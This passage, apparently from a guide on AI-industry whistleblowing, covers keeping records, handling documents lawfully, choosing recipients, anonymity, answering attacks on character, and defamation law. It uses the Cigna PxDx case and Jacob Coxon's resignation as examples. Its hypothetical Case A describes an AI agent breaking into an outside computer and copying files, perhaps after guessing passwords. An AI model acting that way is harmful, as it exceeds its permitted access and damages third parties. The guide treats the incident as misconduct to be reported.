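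Suppose the engineer in Case A asks a chatbot whether she is overreacting, and then how much money whistleblowers get. Both are natural questions, but her employer's lawyer could read them to a jury. Unlike most of Joch's clients, she may also be using a chatbot that belongs to her employer, which might be able to read what she types, or to a competitor, in which case pasting in a log could itself be a leak.

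Chatbot drafts also tend to make the useful facts hard to find. Joch gets emails about a "high-stakes, confidential whistleblower matter with significant leverage", which make the sender sound like a salesman. A clumsy page in the insider's own words about what she saw is more useful to a lawyer.

### Keeping a dated record

The insider should write events down on the day they happen. A good entry gives the time, who was there, what they said, as exactly as she can remember, and where to find any supporting record. In Case A, one entry might read: "Tuesday 4.10 pm. My manager told me and one colleague that security didn't want to warn the victim yet. He said early notice could expose the flaw."

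Such notes help against the charge that she invented her complaint after a bad review. They also show the order of events, which decides many retaliation cases. A court will usually trust them more than her memory two years later. The company's lawyers will probably read them too, so she should leave out insults and guesses about motive, and include facts that don't help her, such as the manager's reason for waiting.

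The notes should be kept in a paper notebook or on a personal device, because the company can take back a work laptop without warning. They shouldn't contain pasted code or log entries. Joch recalls that whistleblowers used to forward incriminating emails to their personal accounts, which employers didn't systematically look for then but do now. Secret recordings are even riskier. California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, while New York requires only one person's.

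Proof of good work protects an insider against a sudden claim that she was always a poor employee. Appraisals, bonus letters and messages of thanks all help, if she may lawfully keep them and they don't describe secret projects. In California she can ask for a copy of her personnel file, and the employer generally has 30 days to provide it. Asking the week before she reports may alert managers, so it is better to collect these papers every year.

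### Separating what she saw from what she inferred

A critic needs to disprove only one statement in a report to cast doubt on the others. If a report makes five independent claims and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. The insider can reduce this risk by dropping weak claims and limit the damage from a mistake by labelling her inferences.

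The engineer in Case A saw log entries showing that the agent logged in to an outside computer and copied files. She inferred that the computer's owner hadn't agreed to this, perhaps because the agent had first tried hundreds of passwords. Her manager said the company hadn't told the victim, but she doesn't know whether that's true. If the company told the victim last week, a report that separates what she saw, what she inferred and what she was told would still be mostly right, but one that accused the company of a cover-up could be discredited.

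She should also write down the best innocent explanation she can think of and what would prove it. For example, the victim might have hired the company to test its security, and there would then be a contract. An official who sees that she has already looked for the contract will find it harder to dismiss her as an alarmist.

### Finding a second witness

A second witness makes it much harder to blame the report on one person's grudge. The best witness saw the events independently. If the engineer asks a colleague to read the log and say what happened, without first giving him her own view, his answer is stronger evidence than his signature on her letter. Both of them can still be misled if the log is wrong.

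One well-placed witness may be enough. Asking colleagues is risky because any of them might tell a manager. A large group can also look like an organised campaign, which is roughly what David Sacks suggested about Coxon's resignation.

An insider who has nobody safe to ask at work can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to put questions anonymously to independent technical experts she has helped choose. The questions must not reveal confidential information, so the experts can tell her whether a type of behaviour is dangerous but can't confirm that it happened.

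### Taking documents

Documents are an insider's best protection against attacks on their character, but taking them gives the employer its easiest accusation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists taking company documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law", an important but narrow exception.

The main US protection is federal immunity from trade secret lawsuits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It covers confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to a lawyer or government official, as well as trade secrets included in a sealed court filing. Contractors have the same immunity as employees.

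The act doesn't cover reports to journalists, private safety groups or foreign regulators. It also doesn't cover dangers that break no law, which excludes many warnings about unsafe models. It doesn't excuse someone who obtains material unlawfully, such as by using a colleague's password.

Even someone who seems to qualify for the immunity may have to defend a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee cited the immunity and asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claim, but the judge refused because it was too early to know what he had taken and how he meant to use it.

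Copying too much is the most avoidable mistake. Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a defence company, copied almost 11 gigabytes of files when she believed her employer was defrauding the government. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers California, held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The judges saw some merit in protecting whistleblowers who take documents, but not those who take so many without considering which they need.

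Charles Erhart, an auditor at a California bank, did better. He took files related to problems he had reported, and the bank sued him. A judge let him argue that the public interest justified taking them, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation. The cases are hard to compare exactly, but an insider who can explain why she needed each page is in a much stronger position.

An insider often doesn't need to copy a log. She can write down its name, its location, the time of the entry and the date the system will delete it, and a regulator can then demand the original. The company could delete the log first, so a lawyer may decide to send a formal request to preserve it or to have her copy a few pages.

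Classified material needs much stricter handling, because disclosing it to the wrong person can be a crime. An insider should leave it on the government's systems and ask an inspector general how to report it securely. Her lawyer may need a security clearance to hear the details. In 2017, Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor to the National Security Agency, mailed a classified report to a news site. The site showed officials a copy to check that it was real. Investigators found that six people had printed the report, and that Winner was the only one of them who had emailed the site from a work computer. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

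### Proving that a model made the decision

To prove that an employer concealed an AI's role, an insider has to show both what the model did and what the employer told people about it. No single record shows both, and the employer will have an answer to each one.

| Record | What it can show | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and settings on the day | Which system produced the result | "We have replaced that version" |
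| Log entry with a case number | That the model handled this case | "It only gave advice" |
| Override rate | How often people changed the model's result | "The model is accurate" |
| Time per decision | Whether anyone could have read the file | "The official read it earlier" |
| File-access record | Whether anyone opened the file | "The summary was enough" |
| Letter to the person affected | Who the employer said had decided | "That is standard wording" |

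The version matters because developers change models often. A tester who tries the current version in December may find nothing wrong, even if the June version refused every third claim.

An override rate means little without an estimate of how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model in Case B refused 10,000 claims, and auditors who checked a random sample estimated that 500 of the refusals were mistakes. If officials changed ten decisions, they caught at most ten of the 500 mistakes, or 2 per cent. The agency could then no longer attribute the low override rate to the model's accuracy.

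### The Cigna example

The best-known attempt to prove something like this concerns the American health insurer Cigna and a tool called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. PxDx is an algorithm far simpler than a modern AI model. It compares the code for a patient's treatment with the code for the diagnosis, pays the claim if the pair is on a list, and otherwise puts it in a batch for refusal.

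In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were signing these refusals without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, shared among all the doctors over two months. At that rate, the doctor with 60,000 refusals would have needed about 20 hours. At five minutes per file, she would have needed 5,000 hours, and a month has fewer than 750.

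An insider should try to get the time spent on each decision as well as the average, because the average doesn't show how the time was divided among the files. The doctors would also have averaged 1.2 seconds if they had spent two minutes on one file in every hundred and not reviewed the other 99.

Cigna called the report "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. It also said the process let it pay providers quickly and gave its doctors time for complex cases, and that a refusal should not cost patients extra if they used in-network providers. In a programme carried by OPB, a ProPublica reporter agreed that PxDx approves some claims automatically, but said the investigation was about the ones it refuses. Cigna's points about speed and cost may be true and would matter to a regulator, but they don't explain how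 a doctor can judge medical need in about a second.

The figures were hard to dismiss because, as ProPublica later explained, they came from Cigna's internal spreadsheets. The reporters had also spoken to former officials. One of them, Alan Muney, was once Cigna's chief medical officer and had helped develop PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna could not easily claim that he didn't understand how PxDx worked, though in court it said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process.

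The speed of the refusals doesn't show how many were wrong. In a letter to Cigna, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers noted that about 80 per cent of certain denials outside its commercial plans were reversed, and suggested that PxDx refusals might be wrong just as often. They might be, but people tend to appeal when they have a good case, so the share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of refusals that were mistaken.

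Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In that order, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, as Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains. He also dismissed the other claims of three patients because Cigna said PxDx had never evaluated their requests, according to Courthouse News. The remaining three could go on arguing that Cigna had failed in its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law.

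The judge found those arguments plausible but did not decide whether they were right. That May, Cigna (2025) replied to the complaint, denying that its decisions had broken federal law on benefit plans and even that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx plainly is one in the ordinary sense of the word, but an insider can avoid the argument by describing what a tool does. The case was still pending in January 2026, when Law360's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp., et al* listed it among the healthcare AI disputes to watch.

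Three patients were removed from the case because they couldn't connect their own claims to the tool. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider problem because insurers sometimes deny using an algorithm on a particular claim, and patients can't easily check. An insider often can, so the analyst in Case B should find out which table links each claim number to the model. That information would probably help a claimant's lawyer more than any average.

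### Comparing the recipients

The best recipient can obtain the evidence and make someone act on it, preferably before the employer describes the insider as unreliable, though no recipient is best at everything.

| Recipient | Power to act | Confidentiality | Exposure of the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Can fix a small fault the same day | Little | Immediate, and the manager may be to blame |
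| Company hotline | Can open an inquiry | Depends on who runs it | Moderate, since few people know the facts |
| Board | Can overrule executives | Moderate | High if directors ask executives to respond |
| Regulator | Can often demand records and impose penalties | Usually good | Moderate, since its questions may point to her |
| Legislature | Can hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Varies by office | Very high if she testifies |
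| Outside evaluator | Can test a technical claim but compel nothing | Depends on the agreement | High if the employer calls it a leak |
| Journalist | Can only publish, which may move others to act | Usually strong by custom, weaker in law | High, especially if a search for the source follows |

The right regulator depends on what the complaint is about. The law firm K&L Gates gives examples from medicine in *AI in Healthcare* (2025). A complaint that an AI tool misuses patients' data belongs with the federal office that enforces health privacy law. The insider may have a fraud case if a tool misreads normal test results and causes unnecessary tests to be billed to Medicare.

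Most whistleblowers tell their employer first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme. About 75 per cent of those whose reports succeeded in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different populations. If they described the same one, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely as others to suffer retaliation. The true ratio could be quite different, but it makes sense that employers mostly retaliate against people they know have reported.

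There is still a strong argument for telling the employer first. The company can switch off a dangerous agent in minutes, while a regulator may take weeks to understand the problem. An insider who went to her managers first also looks more reasonable later. If she fears that they will discredit her, she can send the regulator her letter on the same day as the internal report, so that the regulator has her account and the location of the logs before it hears from the company.

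Insiders usually go to journalists last. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that almost all of the many whistleblowers its writer has worked with had already raised their concerns informally and then tried an official channel. A reporter can reach the public and sometimes prompts a regulator to act. But publication also makes the company more likely to attack the source, and the insider can't control what the article emphasises.

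Outside evaluators are the hardest reporting channel to judge. They may be the only people outside the company who can understand the evidence, but they can't compel anyone to produce it, and an insider who talks to one may have little legal protection, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers found. If talking to evaluators is part of her job, she should get written permission to do so.

### What the companies promise

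In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, compared nine companies' reporting policies in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10 for quality, Google DeepMind 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Every company scored zero for measuring how well its reporting system works, so outsiders can't tell how many people reported something or what happened to them.

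The scores need checking against the policies. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, but OpenAI's January 2026 policy describes an Integrity Line through which the Compliance team can exchange messages with an anonymous person. OpenAI says it can't use the line's metadata to identify that person.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Staff must check for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who may come from Compliance, Employee Relations or the security team. That check is vital in Case A, where the security team's own conduct is in question. The investigator then discusses the outcome with "the appropriate manager". AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company, but found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders and no right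 of appeal.

How an insider describes a problem affects how the company handles her report. OpenAI treats a possible breach of law or policy as misconduct and investigates it. If she raises an "AI safety concern", Compliance reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The distinction makes sense for honest disagreements about risk, but the engineer in Case A should say plainly that the break-in may have been a crime.

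OpenAI also tells staff that they may go to any government authority without warning the company. Private evaluators aren't on its list of outside authorities.

Anthropic's public reporting policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing dangerous models. Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still leaves the decision with senior management. The institute scored Anthropic zero on having a separate route for complaints about executives. Anthropic has promised internal and external reviews of how well it follows the policy. Other complaints fall under policies that Anthropic hadn't published when AIWI examined this one in December 2025.

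Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own and relies on Google's code of conduct. In answers published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it said that staff can report anonymously through protected channels such as a hotline, and that investigators can look into senior managers without asking management first. These are good answers, but outsiders can't check them against the internal rules.

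Some insiders don't trust any of this. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes an anonymous survey respondent who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider told the group that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. AIWI doesn't say how many people share these views, but an employee who hears an account like these will probably be slower to use the hotline.

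The EU's AI Office has a smaller conflict of interest, because it doesn't work for the company. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of other systems that the office supervises. These people can include contractors and shareholders, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. An insider should check that she has the right form, because the Commission's similar *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires her name and contact details.

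### Whether to stay anonymous

Anonymity is the most direct defence against preemptive discrediting, since an employer can't start rumours about someone it can't identify. It works badly when few people know the facts. If only six people can open an AI agent's logs, a report that quotes them narrows the search to those six, and anyone among them who complained recently will be the first suspect. A hotline's technical protections don't prevent this. An insider can hide better by leaving out details that only she knows, but those are often what make a report convincing.

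An anonymous report also lacks the support of a good reputation. In the earlier example, a respected engineer's report raised an official's estimate of the probability of a break-in from 10 per cent to about 67 per cent. If he thinks an unsigned note is only three times as likely when the break-in is real as when it isn't, his estimate rises to 25 per cent. That may still be enough to make him ask for the log, which can settle the matter whoever wrote the note. A warning that rests on judgement, such as an opinion that a model is unsafe to release, loses much more credibility when nobody can tell who made it.

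Staying anonymous can make it harder to prove later that the employer knew who had reported. An insider can instead give her name to the recipient but not to her employer. The Securities and Exchange Commission also accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, who can answer its questions and later prove who sent the tip and when.

The logs support the engineer in Case A, so she could send an anonymous report to a law enforcement agency with the run number and the time of the break-in. Warning the victim directly could be the quickest way to stop further harm, but if the victim is a private company, she would have no trade secret immunity for anything confidential she told it. The analyst in Case B would do better to give his name in confidence to the inspector general, because investigators will need him to explain how the timing data work. They can get the claimants' files themselves.

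## Answering attacks on motive and character

Once people know who made a report, critics can attack the insider instead of the claim. A good answer limits the damage, but a badly judged one can spread the accusation. Most experiments on this used students reading about invented people, so they are better evidence of the direction of an audience's reaction than of its size.

### How personal attacks work

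In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and 199 other adults a series of scientific claims. Each claim came with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. The personal attacks lowered readers' opinion of the claims about as much as the attacks on the evidence did, and alleging a conflict of interest had about as much effect as alleging fraud. This is a problem for an insider who owns shares or hopes for a reward, because a conflict of interest is easy to allege and often real. However, these readers could not examine the data, whereas a regulator can ask for a log.

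An attack can do damage without asserting anything. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Wegner and colleagues (1981) showed students headlines about people they had never heard of. Depending on the version, the headline about one man was an accusation that he was linked to the Mafia, a question about whether he was, or a denial. The question damaged the students' impression of him nearly as much as the accusation, and even the denial left him looking worse than a neutral headline about his arrival in town. So a manager who asks a reporter whether an engineer has been under strain can do real harm without saying anything she could disprove.

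Corrections help, but some of the damage tends to remain. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson had people read a damaging story about a fictional politician, followed immediately by a correction. Many accepted the correction but still thought less of him than people who had never seen the story.

A correction seems to work better if it explains what really happened. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read reports of a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did if they also learned of evidence of arson. So if a company accuses an insider of breaking quarantine, as Amazon accused Chris Smalls, the insider does better to explain who ordered the quarantine and when than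 just to deny the charge.

### Disclosing first and warning people

Trial lawyers often reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can, which psychologists call *stealing thunder*. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. In the first, 257 students followed a mock criminal trial. Some never heard a damaging fact about the defendant, some heard it from the prosecutor, and some heard it from the defence before the prosecutor repeated it. In the second, 148 students heard a civil case with a similar fact about an important witness. In both, the fact did less harm when the person's own side raised it first, apparently because raising it made that side more credible.

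Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that disclosing damaging information before the other side does stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the tactic was being used on them. An insider who makes a show of her honesty invites the same reply, so it is safer for her to state the damaging fact in a plain sentence.

Warning people about an attack can also weaken its effect. *Inoculation in Political Campaign Communication* (Pfau and Burgoon, 1988) tested this during a US Senate race in South Dakota. Voters received messages that raised and answered likely attacks on the candidate they supported, and later attacks persuaded them less. In a larger online experiment by van der Linden and colleagues (2017), telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change raised their estimates of it by about 20 percentage points. Also showing them a misleading petition erased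 that gain. A short warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed warning about the petition's flaws preserved about two-thirds.

An insider's warning about expected attacks is much more useful if it is specific. An official can check "The company may say that I copied logs, so here is my lawyer's note of what I kept", whereas "They will try to destroy me" sounds paranoid and offers no evidence to examine.

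### Paid witnesses and anonymous reports

A reward may hurt a witness less than critics expect. In *The Effects of Accomplice Witnesses and Jailhouse Informants on Jury Decision Making*, Neuschatz and colleagues (2008) had mock jurors read a trial in which a witness said that the defendant had confessed to him. Half of the jurors who read such testimony learned that the witness had received an incentive, such as a lighter sentence. Knowing about the incentive made no difference to their verdicts.

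This is hard to reconcile with Barnes and colleagues' experiments, in which a conflict of interest did harm. The results may differ because jurors thought the witness was reporting something he had heard, while readers thought the scientist was interpreting data, which leaves more room for bias. If so, a reward would damage the credibility of an insider who says that a model is dangerous more than that of one who says where to find a log entry. Neither experiment involved a whistleblower, so this is only a guess.

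Experiments on whistleblowing mostly measure whether people report or whether anyone investigates. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) had participants play employees who could expose a manager's fraud, sometimes knowing that others would judge them for it. Being judged made them more likely to report when the public could see the fraud's harm, and less likely when it could not. This is discouraging for AI, since outsiders often can't see the harm until an insider explains it.

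In another laboratory game (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), making legal protection easy to get increased both true and false reports, and the false ones gave the players acting as prosecutors less reason to investigate. An insider can therefore be doubted because of the rules she reports under, as well as because of what people say about her.

The most realistic of these studies, Hunton and Rose (2011), tested experienced members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. Even these experienced directors considered anonymous allegations less credible and devoted fewer resources to investigating them. They also devoted fewer resources to allegations that threatened directors' own reputations.

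### What to disclose and when to answer

An insider should disclose a fact early if the recipient would feel misled on hearing it later from the employer. For the engineer in Case A, such facts include her shares that vest next year and her arguments in the spring for slower releases. The analyst in Case B should mention the promotion he lost to one of the officials, preferably in the first paragraph. He could write: "One of these officials got a post I applied for last year. The timing records are in the case system and don't depend on my opinion of him."

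An insider doesn't have to tell everyone everything. A past illness has no bearing on whether an agent broke into a computer, and mentioning it to a journalist may only give critics something they didn't have. Her lawyer should know about it, though, in case the employer raises it.

Before answering an accusation, an insider should find out who has heard it. The students in Wegner's study first learned of the supposed Mafia link from the denial, so a public reply to a rumour known to six people could introduce it to thousands. If the accusation has reached a regulator, she should answer the regulator in writing and attach the records. If it is already in the newspapers, repeating it is less risky. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) found that corrections worked better when they clearly restated the false claim that readers had already seen.

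When an employer makes a vague charge such as "mishandling information", it is safer for the insider to ask for details than to guess what the charge means, since a guess could reveal something new. Insults usually need no answer. Silence also makes sense while a lawyer is still checking a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement, or when a reply would reveal something that matters in court. She can still say that she denies the charge and has given her evidence to the regulator.

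Character references rarely solve the problem. In the earlier example, an attack on the engineer's motives left an official with odds of 1 to 6 that the break-in happened, instead of 2 to 1. Even if ten colleagues fully restored her reputation, the odds would only return to 2 to 1, because the colleagues can't tell him what the agent did. Now suppose she tells him where to find a log entry that is 200 times more likely to exist if the break-in happened than if it didn't. If he finds it, his original odds of 1 to 9 become about 22 to 1, or 96 per cent, even if he gives her word no weight. The figure of 200 is invented, and a forged or misread log would be much weaker evidence.

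### What Coxon claimed and who agreed

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 shows how this works for a claim that no log supports. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under but, as Stanciuc points out, did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not take such decisions alone.

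He also reported no particular incident of wrongdoing at Anthropic. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried that it would have to cut corners later. This makes his warning mainly a forecast, and a critic could easily use his honest answer against him.

Coxon's colleagues could confirm or deny one part of his thread. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone, and that executives admitted in private to fears they toned down for the press. Several colleagues confirmed this. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the affair, reports that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account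 "broadly accurate".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported Coxon more than most employers would. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, as paddo reports. A day earlier, he had said slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he also said the industry had lied about the risks for too long. These statements would make it hard for a critic to claim that Coxon had invented his employer's fears.

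The agreement has limits. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and several people at one company can share a mistake. Coxon wrote that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei rejected that remedy, writing in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo concludes that the two men disagreed about who should be in control, not about the danger, which seems roughly right.

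paddo also argues that the thread spread so widely because people inside the companies confirmed it. Hubinger's quick reply may well have helped, but Amodei's can't explain much of it. The post already had more than 115 million views on 9 September, when Mills interviewed Coxon, and 169 million on the day Amodei spoke to CNN.

### The equity he gave up

Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, from the marketing trade site ContentGrip, notes that this made a simple attack on his motives harder but did not prove his argument. Disclosing it early was useful because sceptics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating dangers to make their products seem powerful. Coxon had denied in the thread that his warning was a "marketing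 stunt".

He still held shares in OpenAI, as Mills reports. It isn't obvious in which direction they would bias him. A warning that makes AI sound powerful might raise their value, but a ban on improving models would probably lower it. Readers were entitled to know about the shares either way, and the thread would have been the best place to tell them.

He could also have stated his job and dates more clearly. The thread said he had spent three years doing research at both companies. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) changed this to three years at Anthropic alone, though the article had it right. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, but he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He says he spent four months at Anthropic. paddo cites a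 report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for ten weeks at most, and some critics say six weeks.

These mistakes made Coxon look more expert in safety, and more familiar with Anthropic, than he was. Journalists made them, but a critic who discovers one may blame him. An insider should ask for a correction even when the error is flattering.

Ridicule is harder to correct. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mocked him in the headline, then reported fairly that he did not stand to profit. He had told Mills that the word "doom" was "kind of silly". But CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* reports that he also compared AI development to *The Terminator*, and that comparison is easy to quote without the argument around it.

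### Was it a coordinated campaign?

Coxon's announcement was coordinated to some extent. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo takes this for an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. Companies launch products this way. The timing shows that Coxon planned his announcement, but planning is not evidence that it was false.

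Goertzel traces the planning back much further. He writes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works, and that the college had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. He adds that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a foundation that is one of the movement's main backers. The Capital Research Center took that sum from its reading of the foundation's filings, but Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the detailed records no longer seem to be public. He also mentions that one of the foundation's founders was an early investor in Anthropic, so the money doesn't clearly show whose side anyone was on.

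This history is relevant to how Coxon formed his opinions. If he feared AI before he worked on it, his time at the companies is weaker evidence that seeing the work alarms people. Even if Hubinger holds the same beliefs for the same reasons, he knows what he believes, so his confirmation that Anthropic staff fear extinction still stands, though it isn't independent evidence that the fear is justified.

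The most serious charge concerns Coxon's honesty. On 24 September the media company Pirate Wires said that DEY, a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews, although he had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One unnamed source also said the firm had booked Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to a forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The post includes no reply from Coxon and no date for when the firm began helping him.

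Whether Coxon told the truth depends on the dates. If he made his denial on 9 September and the firm offered to help on the 12th, he told the truth. If the firm was already working for him, he misled people, and listeners should give less weight to anything that rests on his word alone, such as what executives said in private. The booking of Soares would suggest that the firm knew of the resignation in advance, but it could have known without Coxon having hired it. Emails from the firm to television producers would probably settle most of this.

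Disclosing the firm's help would have done him very little harm. Many people who suddenly receive hundreds of interview requests need help, and a sentence naming the firm and who was paying it would have left Pirate Wires with a much smaller story.

| Question about Coxon | What the answer affects | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How long was he at Anthropic? | How much he could have seen there | Employment dates |
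| Does he own shares in AI companies? | His motive to exaggerate | A list of his holdings |
| Did a public relations firm help him? | Whether he was honest about his backing | The date and terms of the arrangement |
| Did he fear AI before he joined? | Whether the work itself changed his mind | Funding records and earlier writing |
| Do senior staff fear extinction? | Part of the warning itself | Their own statements |

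The first four questions are fair, and a journalist should ask them, but their answers can't settle the last one. Even if the resignation was "orchestrated", as David Sacks suggested, that would not make Anthropic's plans any safer.

### Attackers outside the company

Coxon resigned, and Anthropic does not seem to have led the attack on him, so he would have little basis for a retaliation claim against the company. Officials, investors and commentators did most of the attacking. Employment law, including the strongest whistleblower statute in the country, would not have protected him from them because they never employed him.

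One American criminal law does apply to outsiders. Since 2002, it has been a federal crime to deliberately harm someone, including by interfering with their livelihood, in retaliation for their giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The law would not help Coxon, who made his warning in public and described no crime. It could help the engineer in Case A if she told the FBI about the break-in and an investor then pressed other companies not to hire her. But a prosecutor would have to bring the case, and proving that the investor meant to retaliate would be difficult.

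Threats, stalking and the publication of a home address are matters for the police and the websites involved. The insider should save dated copies before asking for anything to be removed, because the originals may disappear.

### Suing for defamation

Defamation is the main civil claim an insider can bring against both employers and outsiders. In the United States, she must generally show that someone made a false statement of fact about her to another person, was at fault in doing so, and harmed her reputation. "She sold our logs to a competitor" is a statement of fact, but "She is an alarmist" is an opinion, and courts won't impose liability for an opinion unless it implies false facts. The most common attacks on motive are opinions of this kind, so defamation law gives insiders the least help against the attacks they might most want to challenge.

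Well-known insiders have a harder time winning defamation claims. After *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials had to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to public figures, and in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) it explained that people who step into a particular public controversy can count as public figures on that subject. Coxon almost certainly would. An engineer who reported quietly to a regulator probably would not, which is another advantage of reporting that way.

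Defamation suits against federal officials usually fail. If an official made the statement in the course of his job, the law substitutes the government as the defendant, and the government has not agreed to be sued for libel or slander. This would probably protect an under secretary who criticised AI safety advocates on television, and the supervisors of the analyst in Case B if they called him unstable when investigators asked about him. The analyst would do better to use such remarks as evidence of motive in a retaliation claim.

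Suing for defamation is risky even when the insider has a strong claim. Press reports on the lawsuit will repeat the accusation. Truth is a complete defence, so the employer will search her messages for anything that supports what it said, and if she claims emotional harm, it may also get her medical records. In California, a defendant sued over speech on a public issue can ask for an early dismissal, and an insider who loses at that stage normally has to pay the other side's legal fees. California and New York both allow only one year to sue.

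A defamation claim is most useful against a specific, provably false statement that is keeping an insider from getting work. Suppose the company in Case A tells a prospective employer that the engineer sold logs, and her lawyer has records showing that she never copied any. California gives employers some protection for references, but not when they act with malice. A letter with the records attached may get her a written correction, which she can show to the next employer and to the regulator. If the company refuses, a lawsuit lets her demand its internal messages, which might show that managers knew the statement was false.

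Companies can also sue insiders for defamation. Reports to a government agency usually have strong legal protection, but a post on social media has much less. If a company sues, the rule about early dismissal helps the insider, and so does the habit of separating what she saw from what she inferred. A post saying that an agent logged in to an outside computer on a certain date is far easier to defend than one calling her managers criminals.

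## Designing procedures and laws that prevent discrediting

An insider who sues for defamation is trying to repair damage that her employer could have prevented. The best time to protect her credibility is the first few days after she reports, when the company decides who will investigate, whose files to open first and what managers may say about her. A company can set rules for these decisions without a new law. Legislators can make such rules binding, but the whistleblower bills in the US Congress deal mostly with lost jobs and pay, and much less with damage to reputation.

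### Why companies need leak investigations

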